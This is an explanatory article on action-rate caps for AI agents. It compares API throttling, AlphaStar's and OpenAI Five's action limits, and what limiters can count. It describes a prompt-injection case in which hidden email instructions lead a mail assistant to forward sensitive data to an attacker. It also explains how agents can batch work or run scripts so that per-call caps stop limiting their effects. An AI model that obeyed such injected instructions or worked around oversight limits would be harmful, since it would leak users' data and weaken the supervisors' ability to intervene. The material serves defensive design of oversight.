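# Action-rate caps on AI agents, from game-playing limits to API throttling

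## What an action-rate cap is and what it is for

An action-rate cap is a limit on how many actions an automated system may take in a set time, such as 60 requests a minute or 20 emails an hour. DeepMind put one on AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, to make matches against people fair. OpenAI and Anthropic put them on the services customers use to access their models. Security specialists also recommend them for AI agents, to give people enough time to catch mistakes. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions in a loop, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last.

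Suppose someone asks an agent to clear a mailbox of 1,000 unread messages by archiving the newsletters, deleting the spam, answering whatever is easy and leaving the rest. An ordinary program sits between the language model and the mailbox. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as "read", "archive", "delete" and "send". The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and a message. The program runs the operation and returns the result, here the text of message 1. The model identifies the message as a newsletter and sends a request to archive it. The program archives it and reports success, and the model sends a request to read message 2. This continues until the model sends a reply with no request.

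Each of those requests is a tool call, in which an agent asks to run a program or service. "Action" is a broader term for any step by which a system affects something outside itself, such as a tool call, a command in a game or a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model never runs a tool itself but asks other code to run it. A cap is possible because every action has to pass through software that can count it. Usually the developer runs that software. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the tool and the developer sees the call only afterwards, so any counting before the call runs has to happen on Anthropic's side.

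The program in the middle reaches both the model and the mailbox through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to request a service from another. A cap on the model's API limits how often the program can call the model, while a cap on the mail service's API limits how often it can act on the mailbox. The two counts can differ because one reply from the model can include several tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a coding agent that repairs failing tests in four replies containing five tool calls.

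### Caps, budgets, bursts and alerts

A budget limits an agent's total actions, spending or model tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text), however quickly the agent reaches the limit. A budget of 600 actions a day permits all 600 in the first minute, whereas a cap of 10 actions a minute prevents that burst but allows 14,400 actions over a day. Anthropic's software kit for building agents offers two budgets, one on the number of replies that use tools and one on dollars spent. Neither is on by default, and without them the agent runs until the model ends the task.

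A limiter is the software that enforces a cap. It may refuse actions over the cap, drop them silently or hold them in a queue. Most limiters also allow bursts, which are runs of actions faster than the long-run rate, up to a set size. The burst allowance can matter as much as the rate itself. A cap of 60 deletions a minute with no restriction on bursts permits all 60 in the first second, which leaves anyone watching little time to intervene. A limiter can also be stricter than its stated rate suggests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a program that sends ten at once may have requests refused even though it has used little of its allowance for that minute.

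A hard cap stops further actions or spending, while an alert only tells someone that the agent has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both for monthly spending. Traffic continues after an alert, whereas a hard limit makes OpenAI's servers answer each request with an error. The servers take a little time to register that a customer has reached the hard limit, so some extra usage gets through.

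### Restraints that are not caps

Three other restraints often appear alongside caps, and people sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

A fixed delay makes each action take effect a set time after the agent requests it. If deletions wait ten minutes, the mailbox agent can still request 1,000 of them in one minute, but the owner then has ten minutes to cancel them. With a cap of ten deletions a minute instead, the owner has no chance to save the first message, but the agent takes an hour and forty minutes to reach the thousandth.

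An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends this step for high-impact actions in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. For example, the user of a mail assistant would review each draft and press "send". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also sets limits on the reviewer's workload, which can be measured in approvals per hour. When the workload passes the threshold, the operator pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. A cap on the agents' actions can help keep the workload below that threshold, but it does not ensure that reviewers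 read the requests carefully.

A shutdown switch stops the agent. The European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar control in high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that such switches suit agents well, because an automatic switch works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and agents end up in situations nobody foresaw. A switch also does nothing until it is triggered, whereas a cap applies from the first action. When the two are used together, the cap limits how many actions an agent can complete between going wrong and being stopped, a number called its exposure.

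### Four purposes

People cap machines for at least four purposes, and each leads to a different number.

The cap on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is meant to make contests with people fair. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* argues that the game's designers took for granted the physical limits of moving a mouse and pressing keys, so removing those limits changes the game. DeepMind therefore limited AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of a player's speed, and worked out the restrictions with a professional player, Dario Wünsch (DeepMind, 2019). A cap meant for fairness is based on measurements of what people can do, and it doesn't have to leave anyone time to intervene.

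Model providers cap API use mainly to divide limited computing capacity among many customers. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for its caps: to stop anyone from flooding the service, to keep one heavy user from slowing it down for everyone else, and to manage the total load on the servers. Each customer's cap depends on how much the provider can serve and what the customer has bought, not on what the customer's agents do with the replies. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's usage tier as its purchases grow.

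A cap can also limit cost by slowing the rate at which a runaway agent spends. At a hypothetical price of two cents an action, an agent that takes 100 actions a minute spends $2,880 a day, and one capped at 10 spends $288. The capped agent still loses money until someone notices, so a budget is a more direct way to limit the total loss. Providers use both. Anthropic sets a monthly spending limit for most customers alongside its per-minute limits, and says one reason is to prevent accidental overspending.

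The fourth purpose is to leave a person time to step in. OWASP states the reasoning compactly: a limit on the rate reduces the number of harmful actions that fit into a given period, which makes it likelier that monitoring will reveal them before the damage is serious. Its example happens to be a mail assistant. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions hidden in it, a technique called prompt injection. The model reads the email in the ordinary course of its work, follows the instructions, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. OWASP's preferred remedies are to give the assistant a tool that can only read mail, to give it an account with read-only permission, or to make the user press "send". It mentions a cap on outgoing mail separately, as something that reduces the damage without preventing the attack. (OWASP (2026) has since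 published a new edition of the list from which this advice comes.)

A supervisor also needs more than time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, lists three other requirements: usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. If the owner of the mailbox is asleep, or the log shows only that the agent "processed" 40 messages, a slower agent does the same harm over a longer period.

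Because caps have different purposes, a cap that works for one can be useless for another. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, which a customer reaches after buying $5 of credit, an organization can send 5,000 requests a minute to the company's current models. This limit is a sensible way to share servers, but it would not stop an agent from quickly emptying a mailbox. An agent that gets a reply from the model every three seconds and deletes five messages per reply would delete 1,000 messages in ten minutes while using only 20 requests a minute, or 0.4 percent of the allowance. OpenAI does not offer the limit as an oversight tool, so this is not a design flaw, but a customer who sees "rate limit: yes" on a checklist would be wrong to assume that the agent is adequately restrained.

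### Two views of what slowing an agent achieves

Whether a cap chosen for oversight would do its job is a harder question, and there are two opposed views of it.

One reason to cap action rates is that people can oversee slower agents more easily. Gardhouse and colleagues hold that meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor an agent in real time and override it, and they think this is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also lists speed and the volume of decisions among the things that undermine direct review. If speed and volume are the problem, slowing agents down seems an obvious part of the answer. The argument is that harm builds up over many actions, and people notice it only after a delay that they can shorten but not eliminate. The fewer actions an agent can take during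 that delay, the less harm it does before someone stops it.

The other view is that a capable system keeps its most effective actions and drops the rest, so the cap changes little that matters. This change in which actions a system takes, and when, is reallocation. The idea came up early in arguments about AlphaStar. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that a raw count of actions per minute (APM) doesn't measure how accurate the actions are or show which of them take place in combat. A former semi-professional player who commented on the article went further and called the whole debate about APM misguided, arguing that skill at StarCraft consists in working out very quickly which actions to take.

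A little arithmetic shows where the two views part. Suppose an agent without a cap would take n actions, with effects v₁, v₂ and so on down to vₙ, in order from largest to smallest. A cap allows only k of them. If the agent can pick out the best k, and if the effects simply add up, the share of the total effect that survives is

(v₁ + … + vₖ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

When all the effects are equal, this is k/n, and a cap that removes 90 percent of the actions removes 90 percent of the effect. When 10 actions out of 100 account for 80 percent of the effect, the same cap removes only 20 percent. In the mailbox, archiving newsletters is a long series of small, nearly equal steps, so a cap slows it in proportion. But forwarding the one message that contains a password is a single step, so any cap above zero allows it.

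The formula overstates what a capped agent can do when it assumes that the agent knows in advance which actions will matter and can skip the others. In practice, the agent may have to read 300 messages to find the one with the password. The formula also ignores the agent's ability to change its list of actions. An agent limited to ten tool calls a minute can look for a call that does more, such as one command that deletes every message older than a year. It doesn't need bad intent to do this. Anthropic notes that when a developer's settings forbid a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, and a limiter's refusals could plausibly have a similar effect.

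A cap may still help oversight when an agent shifts its effort into fewer, larger actions. A person cannot check 10,000 small actions an hour but might be able to check ten large ones, provided that they are legible and the agent waits long enough for someone to look. In a contest, by contrast, an opponent who concentrates the same strength into fewer moves is just as hard to beat.

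## How AlphaStar and other game-playing systems used a limited number of actions

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players act at the same time. Each gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the other's base, usually in about ten minutes. A player who gives orders quickly can beat a larger army by pulling damaged units back just before they die or switching a whole group from one target to the next. The game also records every command, which makes it useful for studying how a system uses a limited number of actions. DeepMind tried two caps on AlphaStar and ran an experiment that varied the cap.

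Although the most successful programs before AlphaStar had superhuman abilities, such as issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute, no program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's neural network to imitate the commands in recorded games between people. It then used reinforcement learning, in which versions of the program played one another and training reinforced the choices that led to wins. Each action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Because the waiting time was part of the action, training could teach AlphaStar when to act quickly and when to wait.

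### The version that beat two professionals

In December 2018 AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario Wünsch, who competes as TLO, and a week later all five against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. The game has three sides, called races. Wünsch was not playing his usual race, but Komincz was one of the ten strongest players in the world with the race he used. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019.

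AlphaStar could average at most 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute, and all four limits applied at once. DeepMind took these figures from statistics on human players. The software dropped any action over a limit, so an agent that used up its allowance at the start of a battle could not act again until enough time had passed.

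Expressed as counts, the limits are 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60. They don't control how actions are spaced within each period, so AlphaStar could take 50 actions in a quick burst and then do nothing for the rest of the 5 seconds. It could repeat the burst every ten seconds without breaking the other three limits. One early objection exaggerated slightly by saying that the burst could fit into a single second. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds and the program issues at most one action per step, so 50 actions take at least two and a quarter seconds. At that speed, AlphaStar would still be acting at a rate of more than 1,300 actions a minute during the burst, over twice the 600 a minute that the 5-second limit allows on average.

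DeepMind argued publicly, mostly from averages, that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or quicker reactions. Its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported an average of 277 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar, 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. It also reported that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw.

Many viewers did not accept this. People pad their APM with commands that do nothing, such as ordering a unit five times to go where it is already going, and some do so to keep their fingers warm. The game therefore also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out redundant commands. Wünsch's 678 APM was an especially poor comparison. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining that his figure looked so high because of rapid-fire keys and his keyboard setup. DeepMind also conceded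 in the note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, which made the averages much weaker evidence than they had seemed.

Viewers also objected that AlphaStar's actions were worth more than a person's. A person has to move a mouse to a small moving target and sometimes misses, but AlphaStar specified the unit and coordinates directly, so it never misclicked. It could also see everything visible to its side across the whole map, while a person has to move the camera.

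To address the point about the camera, DeepMind trained another version that had to move one, which was almost as strong in internal ratings. Komincz beat a prototype of this version in a live match, although the prototype had trained for only seven days. Neither result helps much to settle the argument about speed, because the new version changed what the program could see but not how quickly or accurately it gave commands.

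### What the replays showed

DeepMind released the recordings of the games, and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI, went through them to find out when each player was fast. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and Komincz 270. Over their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and Komincz 615. (DeepMind's averages are higher for both. They cover more games, and the tool Korzekwa used leaves out camera movements and perhaps other actions. The ratio between the two players is about the same in both sets of figures.)

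AlphaStar looks slower on all of these numbers, but the two players were doing different things when they acted fastest. Komincz peaked early in the game, when little was happening, by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It was moving its units into Komincz's base while keeping them bunched together, concentrating fire on his most vulnerable units and using a special ability to lift others off the ground.

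To find out whether any person fights at that speed, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 recordings of their tournament games. He discarded files that would not open and games that repeated players, maps or match-ups, which left 15. For each player, he noted the three highest five-second peaks in action rate and judged by eye whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He then added two to four more five-second stretches from battles.

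Outside battle, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In battle, their peaks mostly fell between 200 and 350, though a few were much higher. Korzekwa found that the highest peaks mixed fighting with other work, such as ordering new units, which a player can do by holding down a key. He was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone. One winner never went above 215 in any battle he measured. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times in its five games against Komincz, and six times it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

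The exact numbers are uncertain. Korzekwa says that he is not an expert on the game, that he judged by eye what counted as combat, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters because he measured activity in five-second periods. His sample also depended on which players a few Reddit users considered fast. But the gap he found is large, and DeepMind's own note about effective bursts is consistent with it. For anyone setting a cap, the useful result is that AlphaStar was slower than its opponent on average but faster in combat, which the published averages did not show.

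Korzekwa also suggested that AlphaStar seemed to save much of its allowance for the critical moment, which would be a clear case of reallocation. The January limits make that reading doubtful, at least over a whole game. None of them counted actions from more than 60 seconds earlier, so a quiet spell made room for at most a minute of heavy activity. AlphaStar's average action rate also seems to have been well below the limit for a full minute, which suggests that the cap was not what kept it quiet for most of the game. A program trained to win might concentrate its commands in battles with or without a cap, because that is where commands win games. Separating the two explanations would require games by the same program without a cap.

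### The tighter cap

For the next version, DeepMind rewrote the cap with Wünsch's help to allow at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post with the same short title as the first, explains in a footnote what counted as an action. Each action was a complete order, with a choice of units, a command and a target, which the game's own counter could register as up to three actions. Moving the camera also used one of the 22, so AlphaStar, like a human player, had to use actions to look around. The game's counter ignores camera movements.

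Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's two leaders, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that there were also limits over longer windows, to keep the average reasonable. Even without those limits, a cap of 22 actions every five seconds allows at most 264 a minute. The revision mainly limited bursts, which people had complained about. If an action means roughly the same thing in both caps, DeepMind cut the largest five-second burst by 56 percent, from 50 actions to 22, but cut the sustained rate by only 12 percent, from 300 a minute to 264.

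DeepMind made other changes at the same time. The new AlphaStar received full detail only within its camera view and could give some kinds of orders only there. It took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. It also set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later but occasionally several seconds later, so it could be slow to detect unexpected events.

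The new version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server, against people who had agreed that they might face it. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, placing it above 99.8 percent of ranked players. A program can therefore play extremely well under this cap, but it's unclear how much the cap weakened AlphaStar's play, because the new version also trained for longer and by a different method, and had to learn all three races instead of one.

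DeepMind published both APM and EPM figures for these games. Each cell below gives AlphaStar's figure first and its human opponents' figure second. The third column of figures gives the level that a player exceeded only 0.1 percent of the time.

| Race | Average APM | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile of EPM | Highest EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
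| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar took 12 to 23 percent fewer actions per minute (APM) than the people it played. In the same games, it took 3 to 13 percent more effective actions per minute (EPM), a measure that excludes redundant actions. The ranking reverses because about a third of the people's actions were redundant, compared with 8 to 19 percent of AlphaStar's.

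AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than human players' on either measure, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* stresses that they were substantially lower. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because EPM removes commands that have no effect but keeps effective commands that take no skill. A Zerg player can turn a whole row of larvae into soldiers by holding down one key, and every repeat counts. That is almost certainly how a person gets to 4,166 effective actions a minute, about 70 a second, so the figure doesn't measure how fast anyone can aim.

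Duplicate commands also seem to have raised AlphaStar's APM. At three counted actions per order, 22 orders in five seconds should register as no more than 792 APM, but *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports a maximum of 1,192 for AlphaStar as Zerg. Most likely, repeated commands were exempt from the cap, and Zerg is the race that repeats commands most. The exemption looks harmless in StarCraft, but a similar rule for an agent managing a mailbox might let it repeat "delete" any number of times.

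Before DeepMind published its own figures, Korzekwa looked at some recordings from players who believed they had faced the new version. The fastest five seconds he found reached 380 APM, outside battle, whereas the earlier version had often passed 400 while fighting. He had not analyzed these games as closely as the earlier ones, but the drop is large and was found by someone outside DeepMind who had criticized the first cap.

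Wünsch thought the cap had changed AlphaStar's strategy as well as its speed. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the restrictions, the program often favored one type of unit and ended games with one perfectly executed attack. Very soon after the restrictions began, he saw a wider range of strategies. "Once something is less capable mechanically, more intelligence might emerge," he said. Vinyals similarly claimed that the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible. Both men worked on the project, and Wünsch was describing his impression rather than measured results. DeepMind had also run an experiment that bears on his observation.

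### The experiment that varied the cap

DeepMind tested seven versions of the program, each with a different cap, and rated them with Elo, the system that chess uses. A difference in Elo between two players corresponds to an expected win rate. If one player trails another by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The table lists the ratings from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The last column shows the win rate this formula predicts against the version with the normal cap.

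| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per 5 seconds | Elo | Expected win rate against the normal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 | 30% |

The win rates are estimates, since each version earned its rating against a common set of test opponents. DeepMind's paper prints the formula with the constant e (about 2.718) in place of 10, which would raise the figure for a tenth of the cap from 9 percent to 27, but the version with 10 fits the rest of the paper better. The game's built-in "elite" bot has a rating of 603, and the program trained only by imitation has 936. For that gap of 333 points, the formula gives the program an expected win rate of 87 percent with 10 and 70 percent with e, and DeepMind reports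 87 percent.

Halving the cap made no measurable difference. The four-point gap is about as large as the expected error in a rating based on 11,000 games, the number DeepMind played for each version. The program may have kept its best actions and dropped the rest, as the theory of reallocation predicts, or it may have had few actions to drop. An AlphaStar that observes the game every 370 milliseconds makes about 162 decisions a minute, some of which are decisions to do nothing. The full cap allows 264 actions a minute, and half the cap allows 132. The full cap therefore limited the program only in busy moments, and half the cap may not have limited it for much of the game either.

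The tighter caps are more informative because they force a program to give up much of what it would otherwise do. A quarter of the normal cap allows 66 actions a minute, and a tenth allows about 26, or one every 2.3 seconds. Ratings fall at these rates, but a version with a quarter of the normal allowance should still win a third of its games against one with the full allowance. It must be prioritizing some actions over others, and DeepMind describes the cap as creating an "action economy" for that purpose.

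How much a tighter cap lowers the win rate depends on the opponent. At a tenth of the cap, the program should lose nine games in ten to its full-speed counterpart. The same formula predicts that it will still win about 96 percent of games against the elite bot, which plays about as well as a person in the third of the game's seven leagues. A given percentage cut in actions therefore doesn't produce a fixed cut in what the system can achieve.

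The bottom two rows are surprising because doubling the cap made the program weaker, and removing it made the program weaker still. DeepMind suspects that a program with more actions spends its training refining its control of units in battle and learns fewer strategies. That agrees with what Wünsch saw in the earlier version, though both accounts come from the same team. The length of training may also have contributed. DeepMind gave every version the same number of training steps, and if a step is one decision by the program, a version that acts more often gets through fewer games. The result concerns what a program learns in a fixed amount of training and does not show that uncapped systems are weaker in general.

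That guess about training makes sense only if DeepMind trained each version under its own cap, which the paper doesn't state outright. Raising the limit on a program that had already finished learning could not make it start to neglect strategy.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a separate test on a program that had finished training. DeepMind took the version trained only by imitation, applied various caps to it and had it play against itself. The normal cap did not affect its performance, as one would expect of a program that copies people and so mostly keeps to a human pace. Operators of most AI agents today set the cap after training, so this test is closer to their situation than the better-known table, although it used a weaker player that had not been trained to win.

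DeepMind also simplified the conditions of the main experiment. The programs played on one map, with the same race on both sides, and trained for less time than the full AlphaStar and without the specialized opponents that had exposed its weaknesses. Each cap has only one rating, so the results don't show how much two training runs under the same cap would differ. The collapse at a tenth of the cap is too large for chance to explain, but chance might explain the 129-point drop at double the cap.

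### OpenAI Five and its fixed clock

OpenAI slowed its own game-playing system, OpenAI Five, in a simpler way. The system played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players compete and each player controls one hero. It beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the game runs at 30 frames a second and that the system acted only on every fourth frame. Each hero could therefore take 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute, and the team could take 37.5 a second. AlphaStar's later cap allowed 4.4 a second for an entire army. The games are too different for these figures to show which limit was fairer, but they do show that "limited to a human scale" can mean very different rates.

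OpenAI skipped frames to make the games run faster in training and to bring the system's reactions closer to a person's. The system could respond to a surprise after 167 to 267 milliseconds, depending on when in the four-frame cycle the surprise came. Controlled experiments put human reaction time at about 250 milliseconds, but Berner and colleagues think people are probably slower in the middle of a game, so the system probably reacted faster than a person playing Dota.

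Under AlphaStar's cap, holding back for two seconds left more actions available for the next three. OpenAI Five ran on a fixed clock that gave it one opportunity to act every 133 milliseconds, and it could not save unused opportunities for a busier moment. It could still choose the most valuable action each time. The fixed clock prevented the kind of burst that caused the AlphaStar dispute, but it allowed a high rate all the time.

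The system had a little freedom over timing, since it could delay any action by up to three frames to choose the exact frame on which it took effect. Berner and colleagues found that the system did not learn to use this option and did better when every action took effect at the start of the interval. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that a capable system will exploit any freedom a cap leaves it. The option could shift an action by at most a tenth of a second, so the system had little reason to learn to use it. The same system might have made good use of the chance to save up actions for a fight.

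OpenAI Five later won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. It played all of them at the same action rate, so we can't tell from these results how much of its strength depended on that rate. The AlphaStar experiment, though simplified, is better evidence on that question.

### What a game cannot show

The experiment measured how often a slowed program wins. A cap meant for oversight is supposed to limit how much harm an agent can do before a person stops it, and a cap that reduces wins may not reduce harm. Winning at StarCraft takes a long series of commands that build on one another while an opponent works to undo them, so a player allowed too few commands loses. The mailbox agent could forward a password with one command, with no opponent trying to undo it.

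AlphaStar's opponents were trying to beat it, and nobody was trying to supervise it. The opponents saw only part of what it was doing and could not stop it or reverse its moves. The matches therefore never tested whether a person with more time would notice a harmful action and prevent it.

Korzekwa's work on the recordings after the games was the closest anyone came to supervision. He had expected it to be very easy to separate the commands that mattered from the ones that did not, but he found it difficult, even though he had a complete list of commands and could replay any moment. He thought a few months of study and some software of his own would have brought him closer to an answer, but not all the way.

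## Choosing what to count and whose actions to add together

Even in StarCraft, where every command has a fixed form, DeepMind had to decide what counted as one action. An agent that works on a mailbox or a set of files has no natural unit of action. It can delete one message or a thousand with a single call, and either counts once toward a cap on calls. Whoever sets a cap therefore has to make two choices, either of which can matter more than the cap's size: what to count and, because agents can start other agents, whose counts to add together.

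### Five things a limiter can count

The simplest unit is the model request, one message from the agent's program to the model. The model provider can count requests without knowing anything about the agent's tools, and so can a gateway, a server through which an organization routes all its AI traffic. Counting requests measures fairly well how often the model gets to make a decision, but it is a poor measure of how many actions follow, because one reply can contain a script that makes hundreds of tool calls.

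Token counts roughly track what the provider charges, and the provider or a gateway can cap them. A token cap catches an agent that reasons for an hour over a small problem, which a request cap might miss. But token counts have almost no relation to harm. An agent can forward a password in a few dozen tokens and use thousands to summarize a long report, which changes nothing.

Amazon's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes how agents run up costs in different ways. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests, one that reasons at length uses many tokens, and one on a long research job holds a connection open while little traffic passes. Amazon's gateway can cap all three, because an agent limited on only one could still exhaust a service through the others. But these caps only measure what the agent consumes, and a mailbox owner also needs to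 know what the agent does to the mail.

Tool calls are closer to that. The program that runs the tools, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, can count each call and refuse it before it takes effect. But a cap on tool calls counts a read the same as a delete. If the mailbox agent has to read 1,000 messages and delete 300 of them, a cap of ten calls a minute makes the job take 130 minutes, including 100 minutes of reading, which destroys nothing.

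Counting only write actions avoids most of that delay. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents, separately counts calls that modify data or trigger an interaction with a third party, and uses a language model to decide which tools belong in that group. The program that runs the tools can enforce a cap on these calls as easily as a cap on all calls. However, the label applies to a whole tool, and some tools can both read and write data. A tool that runs typed commands can list the contents of a folder or erase them, so the operator must either count every use as a write or inspect each command.

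Reading can also do damage. If an agent puts a password into a web address and looks it up, it sends the password to whoever runs the site. The definition in *RATION* covers this, because the lookup is an interaction with a third party, but the count will include it only if the web tool was labeled correctly.

The most direct unit is the effect, such as a message deleted, a record changed, a person emailed or a dollar moved. A cap on effects works the same way however the agent splits or batches its work. It is hard to find somewhere to enforce such a cap, because neither a model provider nor a gateway that sees only a command's text can tell how many database rows the command will delete. The database can, but it has to count the rows before deleting them, since a command to delete everything older than a year doesn't state a number. The operator also has to name the effects in advance,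 so harmful effects that nobody thought of aren't counted.

### How one counted step can contain many effects

A single tool call can perform many operations. In a shell, the program that runs typed commands, one line can repeat an operation on every file in a folder, and a limiter on tool calls counts that as one call. Many services also have batch endpoints, which apply the same operation to a list of items. Programmers built loops and batch endpoints to save time long before anyone worried about AI agents, and an agent that uses them is usually just working efficiently.

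A newer method is for the model to write a program that calls the tools. AI companies now encourage this, mainly to reduce costs. In the ordinary loop, the model reads a description of every available tool and the result of every call, which becomes slow and expensive when an agent has hundreds of tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools.) When the agent writes code to do this, it loads only the two tool descriptions it needs, and the transcript goes straight from one service to the other. Anthropic says this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7 percent.

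The agent makes the same changes to the sales database in both versions. A token allowance that is enough for one job the old way is enough for 75 the new way, so an operator who relied on tokens to limit the agent's actions would have loosened the cap 75-fold by changing how the agent calls its tools.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, reached the same design independently. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai give the agent a single tool that runs code in a sandbox, which can reach the outside world only through the connected tools. They argue that models write code better than they make tool calls because their training data contains far more real code. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post with the same short title, applies the idea to Cloudflare's own API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints. The agent gets one tool to search the endpoints and another to run code against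 them. Describing these two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, whereas describing a separate tool for every endpoint would take 1.17 million.

In Carey's worked example, an agent inspects a website's defences against floods of traffic in four tool calls. The last call makes two API requests, but it could make two hundred and the count of tool calls would still be four. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the company has since made code mode the default on its portals, where an organization collects the tools its agents may use, although the connecting program still selects it with an option in the portal's address.

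A limiter can still count the calls made inside the code if it sits somewhere they pass through. In Varda and Pai's design, every call leaves the sandbox through the agent's own program, which forwards it to the right tool, so the developer can count it there. In Carey's design, the code runs on Cloudflare's servers, so the developer sees one call and only Cloudflare can count the rest.

In Anthropic's version, a script can call tools, but the developer's program still runs them. *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets, which takes 20 rounds through the model in the ordinary loop but can be done with a single script. The script pauses at each lookup until the developer's program returns the result. Each lookup counts separately toward the rate limits and has a field showing that code made it. A script can call a tool only if the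 developer has allowed it, so a developer could let scripts use "read" but not "delete".

Operators have good reason to turn the feature on for repetitive work. Anthropic found that it cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent on a project-management test with 75 tools, without affecting accuracy. It raised costs by about 8 percent on a customer-service test in which each step needed only one or two calls. The savings are largest when an agent does the same thing to many items, and those are also the jobs in which the number of scripts differs most from the number of effects.

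In the ordinary loop, the model sees the result of each call, so a strange result on the third deletion may lead it to stop. When it runs a script, it normally sees only the final output, and a script with a faulty test for spam can run through all 1,000 messages before the model reads anything. A limiter that counts every call inside the script doesn't restore this safeguard. But a cap on those calls matters more than it does in the ordinary loop, because a person may be the only one able to notice the mistake partway through.

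### The same 500 changes counted as 500, 5 or 1

An agent that has to correct a company's name in 500 files can edit them one at a time, in batches of 100, or with one shell command that runs a loop. The table compares a cap of ten tool calls a minute with a cap of ten changed files a minute, leaving out the time the edits take.

| Method | Tool calls | Files changed | Time under the cap on calls | Time under the cap on files |
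|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per file | 500 | 500 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| One call per 100 files | 5 | 500 | Under a minute | 50 minutes |
| One command with a loop | 1 | 500 | Under a minute | 50 minutes |

If a supervisor takes five minutes to notice that the agent has the new name wrong, the cap on files limits the damage to about 50 files however the agent edits them, while the cap on calls does so only if the agent edits one file per call.

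Counting files, as in the last column, is harder than it looks. If a call names 100 files, a limiter that allows ten a minute can split the call and release ten files at a time, or refuse it and require smaller batches. It can't split the loop this way, because the command may not name the files. Only the system that stores the files can count them as they change.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, avoids that problem by counting later. Its Agentic Workflows service runs AI agents on those projects. To change code, an agent edits a private copy and then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can review before adopting. A separate job checks the pull request before publishing it. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* are one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. Whether the agent edited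 its copy with 500 calls or one loop doesn't matter, because the edits haven't affected anyone else yet.

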